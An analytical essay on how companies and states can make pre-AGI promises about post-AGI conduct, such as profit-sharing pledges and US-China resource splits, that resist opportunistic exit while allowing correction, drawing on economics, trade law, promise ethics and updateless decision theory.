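# Promises about conduct after AGI that can survive large gains in knowledge

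## What a promise about post-AGI conduct is, and two ways it can fail

A post-AGI conduct commitment is a promise that someone makes before transformative AI exists about how they will act once it does. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Transformative AI is AI that changes economic and political power on the scale of the industrial revolution. AGI could exist for some years before money and power shift much. The shift in power is what matters for these promises, because it gives the promiser something to share or seize. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) note that several American developers openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks.

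Companies, states and individuals can all make such promises. The Windfall Clause, for example, is a proposal that AI firms commit in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. Anthropic describes a similar but looser plan in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The company commits 5% of its shares to a fund for public purposes, and its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The 5% is firm, but the later additions, which would matter most if AI made the company vastly richer, are at the board's discretion. Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (2026) that OpenAI was also exploring ways to share AI profits.

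Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) sketches a deal in which the United States and China agree to fixed shares of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise end up with nearly everything.

A founder might pledge future wealth, as Anthropic's seven cofounders did when they pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values the pledged equity at $112 billion, based on the price of the company's November 2026 stock market listing. In its filing for the listing, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, which would put the pledged 80% at about $21 billion in all. That estimate left out fundraising talks at nearly twice the company's previous valuation.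 Doubling it to allow for those talks gives about $42 billion, and by November the cost of keeping the promise was more than twice that.

### Two failures

Some promises require their maker to give up more as the maker becomes more successful. Such a promise is vulnerable to opportunistic exit, in which the maker drops it because breaking it has become advantageous, though nobody has shown that it was mistaken. A promise is credible when others have good reason to expect its maker to keep it even when breaking it would be advantageous.

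Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and give two reasons why AI makes such a promise harder to believe. First, power may shift, so that a fine or ruined reputation that looks severe today may look trivial to a state with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in capability large enough to overpower all others. Second, the people behind the promise may change. Officials leave, and the aims of those who stay may change as dominance comes within reach, so the signers' sincerity is weak evidence of how the state will later act.

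A promise can also fail in the opposite way, by holding when it should break. It may leave no room for justified exit, which means dropping or changing a promise because better knowledge shows that it was mistaken. At the extreme, the result is lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to reverse for a very long time. Patell and Guest see this danger in one of their more ambitious ideas. If engineers could make every future AI system respect the sovereignty of states, someone could use the same technique to fix malicious or badly chosen principles in place.

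Regret alone doesn't show that a promise was mistaken. A homeowner who buys fire insurance and never has a fire has lost money but made no error. Similarly, a state that agrees to split future resources evenly and then pulls ahead will wish it had not signed, but both sides signed to protect themselves in case the other pulled ahead. Forethought contrasts this with a person who signs away future resources because they see no use for more, and later realises how much they could have done with them. That person's original reasoning was poor. But a promiser who merely regrets the bargain has an incentive to claim that they have also discovered a flaw in their reasoning.

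One way to strengthen a promise is to make it very hard to break, as Argentina tried to do with its currency. In early 1991, with prices rising 27% a month, the government tied the peso to the US dollar at one to one. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) explains that governments hold back from firm commitments because they are harder to abandon. Argentina made a firm commitment anyway, and at first the policy worked. Inflation fell to single digits in 1993 and stayed low, according to the International Monetary Fund Independent Evaluation Office's *Report on the Evaluation of the Role of the IMF in Argentina* (2004).

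Then the dollar rose, Brazil devalued its currency in early 1999, and Argentina needed a cheaper peso, which the peg ruled out. Output and prices fell. By then so much of the economy ran on dollars that leaving the peg would have been extremely costly. IMF staff began to think about exit strategies but did not raise them with the government, partly because they feared a leak would set off a run on the peso. Argentina defaulted on its debt in December 2001 and gave up the peg the next month, in one of the worst currency crises of the period. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office puts much of the blame on government budgets that were inconsistent with the peg, so the rigidity of the promise was only part of the cause. But the cost of leaving, which had made the promise believable, also kept Argentina on the peg after there were good reasons to leave.

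The same thing happens with any penalty that applies regardless of the promiser's reasons. Suppose breaking a promise would cost its maker $1 billion in fines and lost trust. The maker will resist any temptation worth less than $1 billion, but will also leave a mistake uncorrected if fixing it would gain the maker less than that. A $10 billion penalty deters more opportunism and more corrections. It may well deter corrections more effectively than it deters opportunism, because opportunism benefits the promiser by definition, while the gains from correcting a mistake may go mostly to other people.

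A better penalty would apply only to exits without a good reason, but then someone has to check the reason. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) analyses this problem for a person who wants to guard against overspending but expects to learn later how badly they need the money. If outsiders could verify that need, a contract could depend on it, and the saver would be fully protected from temptation without losing flexibility. When only the saver knows the need, more protection means less flexibility. An AI company or a state that wants to be released from a promise would similarly need someone outside to confirm that it has really learned something, and often the evidence will be inside the organisation itself.

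### Three kinds of ignorance

The obvious remedy is to write down the exceptions in advance and specify what to do in each case. How much this can cover depends on what the drafters don't know. In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (2019), Cullen O'Keefe distinguishes three kinds of ignorance about the world after advanced AI.

Uncertainty is not knowing which of several known outcomes will occur, such as whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails. Indeterminacy is not knowing what the possible outcomes are. O'Keefe's example is a die in an opaque bag, with an unknown number of sides. Rolling a seven is impossible if the die is an ordinary cube but possible if it has twelve faces. Unfamiliarity can remain even when the outcome is certain. O'Keefe imagines knowing that he will be transported to Uzbekistan, a country he has never visited, but having little idea what being there is like.

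A contract about the coin needs two lines, one for heads and one for tails. When there are so few outcomes, the parties can agree on who owes what in each. They can't list every outcome for the die. They can add a line for "any other result", but it would govern cases that neither of them has thought about. A formula does somewhat better. "Pay ten dollars for each point rolled" covers a seven or a nineteen even if nobody foresaw it, much as a promise of 10% of profits covers profits of any size. But the formula relies on the die having numbers. If the faces turn out to show colours, it yields nothing, just as a share of profits yields nothing if the gains from AI never show up as profit.

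The list also fails when a situation is unfamiliar. The drafters can easily write "if we are in Uzbekistan", but they lack the judgement to complete the sentence well. Forethought describes a similar case from the 1990s, when the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people had no experience of stock markets and were struggling through hyperinflation, and they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, leaving a small group of insiders with extreme wealth. Even with the vouchers in hand, people had difficulty seeing what they were worth or what selling them would mean.

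O'Keefe warns of "naïve agreements", which do harm when people apply them literally in circumstances nobody had contemplated. He proposes leaving some binding decisions until after advanced AI arrives, within limits the parties set beforehand, and surveys legal tools for doing so, from option contracts to arbitration. But by then one party may be far stronger than the other, and it may use the flexibility to make the promise meaningless.

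### Facts, values and concepts

These kinds of ignorance describe the drafters when they sign. Later knowledge can overturn a fact, a value or a concept behind the promise, and each gives a different kind of reason for release from it. A company might, for example, promise a tenth of its profits to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

The company might learn that it had a fact wrong. For example, the payments might mostly push up rents in the towns where those workers live, so that the money ends up with landlords. The company's aim and the words of the promise would still make sense, but the payments wouldn't achieve the aim. An outsider with access to the data could confirm this, so of the possible grounds for leaving a promise, a factual error is the easiest to police.

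The company's values might change instead. The payments work as planned, but the company comes to believe that people in poor countries have a stronger claim on the money, or that AI systems do. Forethought warns that people may make early deals based on moral mistakes and regret those deals once AI has helped improve moral thinking. No audit can settle whether a company has corrected a moral mistake, because its values may change when it thinks harder or when it becomes powerful, and the two kinds of change can look alike from outside and sometimes from inside.

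A concept might also stop fitting. "Worker", "job" and "profit" describe today's economy well enough. But if AI agents did most of the work through a changing web of legal entities, there might be no clear answer to what one company's profit was. The promise would then be neither clearly kept nor clearly broken. An old word can also come to cover a new kind of thing. Forethought points out that in the early twentieth century nobody could legally own part of the radio spectrum, and that people laughed at the first serious proposal to auction it. The first American auction raised more than $600 million, later ones have raised tens of billions of dollars, and companies now routinely trade spectrum licences. Someone who promised in 1910 to share "all my property" would not have considered whether that included a band of radio frequencies.

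All of this happens without AI, but usually slowly enough for people to renegotiate their agreements. O'Keefe notes that a fast transition makes each kind of ignorance worse. If research ran at ten times its usual pace, a ten-year promise would have to last through a century's worth of discoveries. New technologies would overturn factual assumptions and create new things to own, trade and care about, which would strain the concepts a promise relies on. Moral views could change as well. Forethought thinks that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own further development, might resolve long-running moral questions within a few years. That is much more speculative, since moral questions today seldom reach an answer that compels agreement, but a change in values could upset a promise even if it didn't bring people closer to the truth. Speed also increases the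 temptation to break a promise, because one party can pull far ahead before anyone has had time to renegotiate.

### Families of design

Several devices aim to keep a promise firm against temptation while leaving room for correction. In an ontology-conditioned commitment, the drafters specify what happens to the obligations if their ontology, the concepts they use to describe the world, stops fitting it. Release rules set out in advance which discoveries excuse the promiser, and contract and treaty law already offer some models. A sunset clause ends the obligation on a set date or event unless the parties renew it. A procedural commitment is a promise to settle a matter later by a stated process, without guaranteeing a particular result. Amendment rules determine who may rewrite the promise and how. They often entrench the promise, making it harder to change than an ordinary rule, for example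 by requiring a supermajority. Enforcement mechanisms give the promiser more to lose by breaking the promise, or take away the means of breaking it.

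## Why promise early, and how much freedom to change course to keep

The surest way to avoid a mistaken promise is to wait. A company or state that promises nothing until after transformative AI arrives will know much more about what its wealth and power can do. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) gave economists a way to measure this advantage for choices such as whether to develop a wilderness, which nobody can restore afterwards. Economists call the measure quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of what a decision-maker learns by putting off an irreversible step.

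In an invented example, a government can build a dam worth 100 by flooding a valley. Left alone, the valley is equally likely to be worth 40 or 140, depending on whether its plants turn out to have medical uses. Its expected value is 90, so building now brings an expected gain of 10. If the government waits for botanists to report, it will build only if the valley is worth 40, for a gain of 60. The chance of that is one half, so waiting brings an expected gain of 30, which is 20 more than building now, as long as the delay itself loses little.

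The calculation applies when a decision involves uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn, and a binding promise about post-AGI conduct involves all three. A promise that its maker can drop at will is reversible, so the maker gives up little by making it early, but for the same reason nobody should rely on it.

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does. That assumption holds for most knowledge about AI, which will arrive whether or not anyone has promised to share the proceeds. But two states may be able to find out whether they can monitor each other's data centres only by signing a modest agreement and trying, so waiting would teach them little.

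### Deals that depend on ignorance

The dam example also assumes that the government can build next year on the same terms. Some deals won't still be available later. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but no insurer will sell the policy afterwards. Forethought argues that some deals about the world after AGI also work only while the parties don't know how things will turn out, so people must make them early.

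Some of these deals concern material stakes, or how large future wealth will be. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob will each own 100 units if the economy expands enormously and 10 if it doesn't, with even odds. Annie cares only about her average result, while Bob is cautious and would accept a guaranteed 32 units in place of his gamble. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 if the economy expands and Annie will pay Bob 8 if it doesn't. This raises Annie's average from 55 to 66 and makes Bob's gamble worth as much to him as a guaranteed 35.5 units or so. If they waited until they knew the outcome, whoever had to pay would have no reason to sign.

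Other deals concern normative stakes, or which moral view is right. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a better world is simply one with more total wellbeing, and that if so, resources would do a hundred times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way. Each has 50 units. Ben agrees to give Ava all of his if that view proves correct, and Ava agrees to give him 6 of hers if it doesn't. The deal is slightly better than fair for Ben, and it nearly doubles the good that Ava expects to do. She can't do much better with only one partner. In a large market, she could multiply her expected impact by almost ten at most, because she would be betting everything on an outcome she thinks is 10% likely. Ava and Ben also need someone to rule on the moral question, and Forethought suggests a future AI system.

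Private deals like these face a legal obstacle. If most future wealth arrives as a windfall, today's savings will be too small to matter, and the parties will have to pledge income they don't yet have. Common-law courts generally won't enforce a transfer of income from a contract that doesn't exist yet.

Forethought is most hopeful about deals over relative shares of future resources, such as the split between the United States and China, but considers these the hardest to achieve.

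### What an even split is worth

In Forethought's worked example of that split, each country controls 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one country will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other drops to 1. Both agree that the United States has a probability *p* of winning.

The example assumes that each state values resources by their order of magnitude, so that going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The utility of *r* units is therefore log₁₀ *r*. Winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0, which gives the United States an expected utility of 4*p* and China 4(1 − *p*). At even odds both come to 2, the utility of 100 units. Each state would therefore be as happy with a guaranteed 100 units as with the gamble, and an even split guarantees each of them 5,000.

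When the odds are uneven, the favourite gives up more by agreeing to an even split. The utility of 5,000 units is about 3.7, so the United States prefers an even split as long as 4*p* is no more than 3.7, or *p* is no higher than about 92%. By the same reasoning, China prefers one as long as *p* is at least about 8%, so an even split suits both states when *p* is within that range. If *p* is outside it, the favourite would rather gamble than accept half, though it would still accept a larger share.

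| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The last column shows why delay shrinks the surplus. Suppose the odds are even today, but one side will be a 90% favourite by next year. The surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever side that is. Delay also shrinks the expected surplus when one side already leads. If the United States has an 80% chance now and will have either 70% or 90% next year, the expected surplus falls from about 8,400 to 7,700. The leader may still want to hold out for better terms, but Forethought argues that the weaker side can offer it a larger share to sign now, leaving both better off than if they had waited.

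These results depend heavily on the logarithm. If utility rises with the square root of resources instead, a milder form of caution, the gamble at even odds is worth about 2,550 units, and an even split suits both sides only when each has between a 30% and a 70% chance of winning. If a state wants as many units as possible, the gamble is worth slightly more than 5,000 and there is no reason to sign. The logarithm makes more sense for a government that mainly wants its citizens to be comfortable, since the ten-thousandth unit adds little comfort, than for leaders who want supremacy. It also counts only what a state owns, whereas states often care about how much their rivals have.

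The two sides may also disagree about the odds, but the deal can survive a fair amount of overconfidence. If each state thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, each will demand at least 3,981 units, and 10,000 is enough to satisfy both. If each thinks it has a 95% chance, they will demand more than 12,000 between them, and no split will work. The argument for signing now also depends on neither side expecting the odds to move in its favour. A state with a hidden breakthrough does expect that, so it will stall.

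Finally, the loser may keep a substantial share even without a deal. If it would keep 1,000 of the 10,000 units, the gamble at even odds is worth as much to each state as a guaranteed 3,000 units. Both states then prefer an even split only if each has between about a 27% and a 73% chance of winning.

A small promise can provide most of the insurance. In the same example, if the loser would otherwise be left with 1 unit, a promise by the winner to hand over a tenth of what it wins raises the value of each side's position from 100 units to 3,000. Even with square-root utility, the value rises from about 2,550 to 4,000. The winner can decide what to do with the other nine-tenths when it knows more. Forethought proposes a similar limit for individuals, who might be allowed to stake no more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. A cap of this kind largely reconciles the case for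 early deals with the case for waiting.

A deal between two powers doesn't help anyone outside it. Forethought argues that a split between two powers would leave power less concentrated and the world more morally diverse than victory for one, which seems right. But in the example, the United States and China divide everything between themselves, and the other states have no say.

### Rules and discretion

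Even a well-designed early deal must still hold once one party learns that it has won. If the deal was an even split, the winner could then double its holdings by breaking its word. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why promisers often can't be trusted at that point, even if they mean well.

Suppose a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams to protect them. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are there, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, society does best if everyone can copy it freely, but if the government always allowed copying, there would be few inventions. In both cases the government makes the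 best choice available each time and ends up worse off than if it had been bound by a rule.

Kydland and Prescott's argument holds even if officials are far-sighted and know exactly what their policies will do. That makes it a strong argument for binding promises, but it is little help in deciding how to bind someone who expects to learn that the promise was wrong.

Amador and colleagues study that problem using a saver who is tempted to overspend and whose needs nobody else can check. They find that the best plan always includes a minimum level of saving. In the simplest version, the saver can choose freely above that minimum. An AI company could similarly promise to give away at least 5% of its profits and keep full discretion over the rest.

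How much discretion is worth keeping depends on how strong temptation is relative to real differences in need. Suppose money is worth one and a half times as much to a saver in an emergency as in an ordinary year. If temptation makes them overvalue present spending by half or more, they will want at least as much in an ordinary year as a level-headed person would want in an emergency, so their demands are no guide to their need. Amador and colleagues conclude that the best plan in this case leaves no discretion and allows the same spending in both years.

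### Putting a price on exit

A middle course between forbidding exit and allowing it freely is to penalize it. In *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, Ambrus and Egorov (2013) corrected the earlier analysis on this point by showing that even with only two levels of need, the best plan may include a pure loss, or "money burning". The intuition is that someone in real need will accept a loss that someone who is merely tempted would not.

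Monetary economists have proposed something similar for central banks. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but keeps the power to dismiss the banker. Dismissal would do the government some harm, so in ordinary times it isn't worthwhile and the promise of low inflation holds. In a severe crisis dismissal would be worth the harm, and the banker, knowing this, gives way to the government.

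Trade treaties offer the most experience with exits that carry a penalty. Most of them contain an escape clause, which lets a country suspend some obligations temporarily without leaving the treaty. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models a clause that a government can use when domestic industries press it hard for protection, if it accepts a penalty. In the model, governments use the clause constantly and the treaty achieves little if the penalty is too low, while too high a penalty leads a government under severe pressure to prefer abandoning the treaty.

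The record of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, fits this account. A country that used its escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face retaliation. Governments used the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They preferred antidumping duties, which they used more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. These duties apply to imports sold at unfairly low prices and require no compensation. The escape clause also required stronger proof that imports had caused harm. But penalties for leaving a commitment one way clearly do little to restrain anyone who has an easier way out. In the 1990s negotiators banned retaliation for the first three years after a government invoked the escape clause, partly to draw governments back to it.

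In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a country that uses the escape clause pays without being forced, because it wants the others to keep cooperating. The others tolerate its lapse because they may need the clause themselves. The treaty body only has to check that the country has paid. This is attractive, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might not need anyone's cooperation, and then it would have no reason to pay.

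The penalty for abandoning a post-AGI promise has to deter the promiser from cheating but still let them abandon a promise that turns out to be mistaken. It must therefore be larger than what they would gain by cheating and smaller than what they would lose by keeping the mistaken promise.

An invented example shows how much a well-chosen penalty for leaving a promise can achieve. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a promise is mistaken, in which case the promiser loses 50 by keeping it. If it isn't mistaken, there is a 50% chance that the promiser is tempted to break it, so temptation arises 40% of the time. Breaking the promise would then gain the promiser 20 but make others lose 50, a net loss of 30. The promiser loses the exit penalty, and nobody else gains it.

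| Terms of exit | When the promiser leaves | Expected joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| No exit | Never | 10 |
| Free exit | When mistaken or tempted | 12 |
| Price of 15 | When mistaken or tempted | 21 |
| Price of 25 | Only when mistaken | 5 |
| Price of 60 | Never | 10 |

A rigid promise loses 50 in the 20% of cases where it is mistaken, an average of 10. Free exit avoids that loss but lets the promiser cheat 40% of the time at a joint cost of 30, an average of 12. If exit costs 25, the promiser will pay to escape a loss of 50 but not to gain 20. The only remaining loss is the exit payment, made 20% of the time, which averages 5. If the payment went to the other party instead of being wasted, that loss would disappear too.

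A penalty of 15 is worse than none, because the promiser still leaves in every case and also loses 15 each time. The drafters therefore need a fairly good idea of how large the temptation will be. With a penalty of 25, the promiser would also keep a mistaken promise if 40 of the 50 in losses fell on other people, because leaving would then save the promiser only 10.

### When the temptation is too large

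Transformative AI could make the temptation to cheat far larger. Suppose cheating is now worth 1,000 to the promiser and everything else stays the same, including the joint loss of 30. No price can then both deter cheating and permit corrections, because it would have to be above 1,000 for the first and below 50 for the second.

Prices in between make things worse. At a price of 100, the promiser keeps a mistaken promise, because leaving would save only 50, but still leaves when tempted to cheat, because cheating brings 1,000. The expected loss rises to 62. A price allows only the exits that benefit the promiser most, so it helps when the promiser gains more from correcting mistakes than from cheating, and does harm when the reverse is true.

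Tying the penalty for leaving to the promiser's gains doesn't solve the problem. If the promiser must give up 80% of whatever it gains by leaving, it still benefits from both kinds of exit, and if it must give up more than it gains, it benefits from neither.

The parties could instead use a rigid promise with a penalty above 1,000, which would bring the expected loss back to 10, but they may have no way to impose a penalty that large. Halac and Yared (2019), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, study limits on government deficits when penalties have a ceiling. They find that, under certain conditions, the best rule is a single limit that triggers the largest available penalty whenever the government exceeds it. If penalties are weak and extreme shocks are rare, the best rule is one that the government will break when such a shock comes. Such a breach may be tolerable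 for a deficit limit, since the government can return to the limit the next year, but it is much less tolerable for a promise to share power, since a single breach may end the sharing permanently.

The alternative is to allow exit only for certain reasons. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, argue that world trade rules already combine this approach with discretion. Governments may set any tariff up to an agreed cap, but they must show that circumstances justify going above it. Checking these justifications takes resources, so it makes sense to check only the larger departures.

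In the invented example, an examiner who always judged correctly would eliminate both kinds of loss, apart from the cost of the hearings, however large the temptation was. An examiner who wrongly approved a tenth of the opportunistic exits and wrongly refused a tenth of the justified ones would still reduce the expected loss to 2.2, compared with 10 under a rigid promise and 11 if the examiner decided by tossing a coin.

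The size of the temptation still matters, because a promiser with 1,000 at stake can devote a great deal to hiding evidence or pressuring the examiner, and may ignore an unwelcome ruling. The examiner also needs a standard for which findings show that a promise was mistaken.

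## When learning more should release someone from a promise

An examiner who rules on requests for release needs to know that, in ordinary morality, the decision belongs to the promisee, the person who received the promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who wrote that a promisee has a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promiser's will in the matter. T. M. Scanlon, who explains promises by the expectations they create, gives the promisee the same power. Under his rule, someone who has deliberately assured another person that they will do something must do it unless that person consents to their not doing it, or there is some "special justification". A change of mind isn't enough, so a company that has promised a tenth of its profits to workers who lose their jobs to AI, and later regrets it, has to ask those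 workers to release it.

Sometimes nobody can release the promiser. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, treated a promise to someone who has since died as an exceptional case, because the only person who could cancel it is gone. A promise to future generations has this problem from the start. A pledge to nobody in particular is too easy to cancel, because it resembles a promise to oneself. Thomas Hobbes argued, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that a promise to oneself binds nobody, since "he that can bind, can release". Drafters would do better to name a promisee who can answer a request for release, such as an elected council of the workers.

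A promisee may also refuse to release the promiser when they ought to agree. Roth observes in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation* that the power of release brings some responsibility to use it when appropriate. A rival state that profits from the promiser's mistake may not take that responsibility seriously.

### Parfit's Russian

The best-known puzzle about release comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only "his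 corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

The wife made her promise to her husband, so on the standard view he can release her from it. Parfit notes that most people think a promisee of sound mind can always do this, whatever the promise says. For example, a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order can still order them to retreat. The familiar exceptions involve clouded judgement, as when an addict begs for the cigarettes that a friend has promised to withhold, but the husband's judgement is clear. Parfit thinks the wife could still plausibly refuse, because she may regard the young man her husband once was as a different self, who is no longer there to release her. He bases this on his view that a person's survival consists of psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, which can weaken over the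 years.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this argument proves too much. If the older man is separate enough to have no power of release, the younger man had no right to give away the older man's land. The wife is also about twenty years older, and may no longer be the self who promised. If enough of her remains for the promise to hold, enough of her husband probably remains for him to have some say in ending it. Beck concludes that nobody who accepted Parfit's picture could sincerely make a long-term promise. Korsgaard (1989), in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, replies instead that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as the same agent over time, even if no deep fact makes them the same person. If so, the man asking for release is the man who received the promise, and the wife has a much weaker case for refusing.

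The dispute matters for institutions because Parfit compares persons to nations and clubs, which also change by degrees. An AI company could replace its founders, staff and purpose within a few years, and its new managers might then say that a different company made the promise. Parfit says that when a bank robber blames a past self, others can reply, "It was you", and that people can be insincere in choosing when to speak of a new self. Others could give the managers the same reply.

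None of these readings depends on whether the husband has learned anything. Suppose he still cares about the peasants but has discovered that local officials will seize the land as soon as the peasants receive it. His wife's promise still requires her to refuse him. The young man wanted to keep his older self from backing out opportunistically, but he also kept him from doing so for a good reason. He could have asked her to refuse if he had stopped caring about the peasants, and to consent if he could show that the gift wouldn't help them. He could also have promised the land to the peasants themselves, who could then have decided whether to release him.

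### Promises founded on a mistake

Contract law has doctrines of mistake and changed circumstances, but philosophers have said less about when a mistake ends a moral obligation. Scanlon allows a promise to be broken with "special justification", which could cover almost anything. Riedener and Schwind give a more exact condition in *The Point of Promises*. On their account, every valid promise has a point, which is the reason the promiser communicates, openly or by implication, for doing the promised thing for the promisee's sake. The duty ends if that reason disappears. Suppose Leo promises Karen a model ship because she collects them. If she then loses interest, sells her collection and wants the ship for firewood, Leo no longer has to give it to her.

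Losing a private motive for making a promise doesn't release someone from it. If Alice promises to meet Brandon at a pub and secretly hopes to befriend the barman, she must still turn up even if the barman is ill. By the same reasoning, a company that promised to share its profits, partly to placate regulators, can't drop the promise once the regulators lose interest.

The promiser also can't be the only judge of whether a promise has lost its point. In another of Riedener and Schwind's examples, Rose promises to help baptise Sam's daughter for the good of the child's soul, then becomes an atheist after reading a book. She must still help if Sam, knowing all the arguments that persuaded her, could reasonably go on believing in baptism. By the same test, the company may be released from its promise to displaced workers if the payments mostly push up rents, because the workers can see from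 the figures that the money isn't reaching them. But if the company comes to believe that people in poor countries have a stronger claim, it must still keep its promise, because the workers can reasonably disagree.

This is useful because nobody has to settle whether the company's new values are an improvement. However, a company with a correct but disputable moral view must keep paying until it persuades the people it made the promise to.

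Even when the promised act has lost its point, the promiser may owe something else. Riedener and Schwind argue that the duty shifts to whatever still serves the original reason, so the company might have to build housing for the workers. They also let the promiser choose a substitute, within narrow limits. Eve, who promised to wear a red jacket so that a friend could spot her in a crowd, may wear an equally visible yellow coat if she tells him in time. Alice, who promised Brandon an evening at the pub, can't send him records instead, even if they would cheer him up as much, because he could reasonably prefer the evening. For the same reason, a company couldn't replace promised cash with free use of its chatbot.

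### Promises that would now require a wrong

Learning more may also show that keeping a promise would be wrong. Sidgwick reports the common view that a promise to do something immoral doesn't bind, because otherwise people could escape any duty by promising not to perform it. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, disagrees and, following Hart, holds that someone can be obligated to do what they ought not to do. On either view the promiser shouldn't keep the promise, but Owens thinks that a person who rightly breaks it may still wrong the promisee and need their forgiveness.

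Riedener and Schwind take a middle position. Uma promises her friend Theo, who is applying for a job, that she will kill his rival. She has no duty to kill anyone, but she made the promise to help Theo find work, and she still owes him some legitimate help, such as proofreading his application. If the aim itself had been wrong, she would owe him nothing. Their view seems the most useful for promises about AI. If a state promises an ally its most capable AI system for defence, then learns that the ally would turn the system on its own citizens, the state should withhold the system but look for another way to help defend the ally.

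Many real requests for release will mix a good reason with a tempting one. Owens describes a promise to go on holiday with a friend. A conscientious person wouldn't weigh a more attractive invitation received later, because a promise excludes such considerations. A fairly serious injury does count. If the injury isn't serious enough on its own and the better invitation tips the balance, staying away still wrongs the friend. A company that presents a modest discovery and stands to gain a fortune from release should face the same test, which is whether the discovery would justify release if the company gained nothing.

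### Updatelessness and the race to commit

Decision theorists approach the problem from the promiser's side by asking whether a rational agent should stick to a plan after learning more. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned how things turned out. The policy can respond to new information ("share if we win, accept a share if we lose"), but the agent judges the policy by what it knew at the start.

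*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) uses a standard example called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being the kind of person who pays is worth $4,950 on average. Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing, but an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) pays anyway.

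A state that agreed to split future resources and then won the race is in a similar position. Sharing now gains it nothing, but the policy of sharing was worth having while nobody knew who would win. If such a state were updateless, and others could tell, its promise would be credible without any penalty for breaking it.

The same firmness can be dangerous. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves they crash. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. Each driver therefore wants to commit first, which leaves little time to think, and this is called a commitment race. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), worry that early AGI systems will bind themselves this way before they have thought of important possibilities, such as the ideas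 of fairness that the other side might hold.

### Alice and the opponent who never yields

The proposed remedy concerns awareness growth, which means thinking of a possibility for the first time. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new possibility and keeps its plan. An open-minded one works out what probability it should have given the possibility at the start, then follows the policy it should have chosen on that basis.

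Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which Alice's opponent moves first but can predict her policy perfectly. Alice loses 10 if both dare and crash, 1 if she swerves after he dares, and nothing if she dares after he swerves. A normal opponent swerves if he predicts that she would answer a dare with a dare, and dares if he predicts that she would swerve. Let *p* be the probability, judged before the game, that she instead faces an opponent who dares whatever she does.

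If Alice always dares, she loses nothing against the normal opponent and 10 against the stubborn one, so her expected payoff is −10*p*. If she yields to a dare, both opponents will dare, so she loses 1 either way. She should therefore yield when *p* is greater than 1/10.

| Alice's policy | Normal opponent | Opponent who never yields | Average if *p* is 1/20 | Average if *p* is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
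| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Yield to a dare | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose instead that the stubborn opponent has never occurred to her. She plans to dare every time, expecting everyone to swerve, but then her opponent dares and she realises that such people might exist. If she is closed-minded, she drives on, and crashes if the opponent really is stubborn. If she is open-minded, she asks what *p* should have been. She yields if the answer is 1/2. If it is 1/20, she still drives on, even though a crash is certain because only a stubborn opponent would have dared against that policy. Updatelessness requires this because the same policy would have protected her in the other nineteen cases out of twenty.

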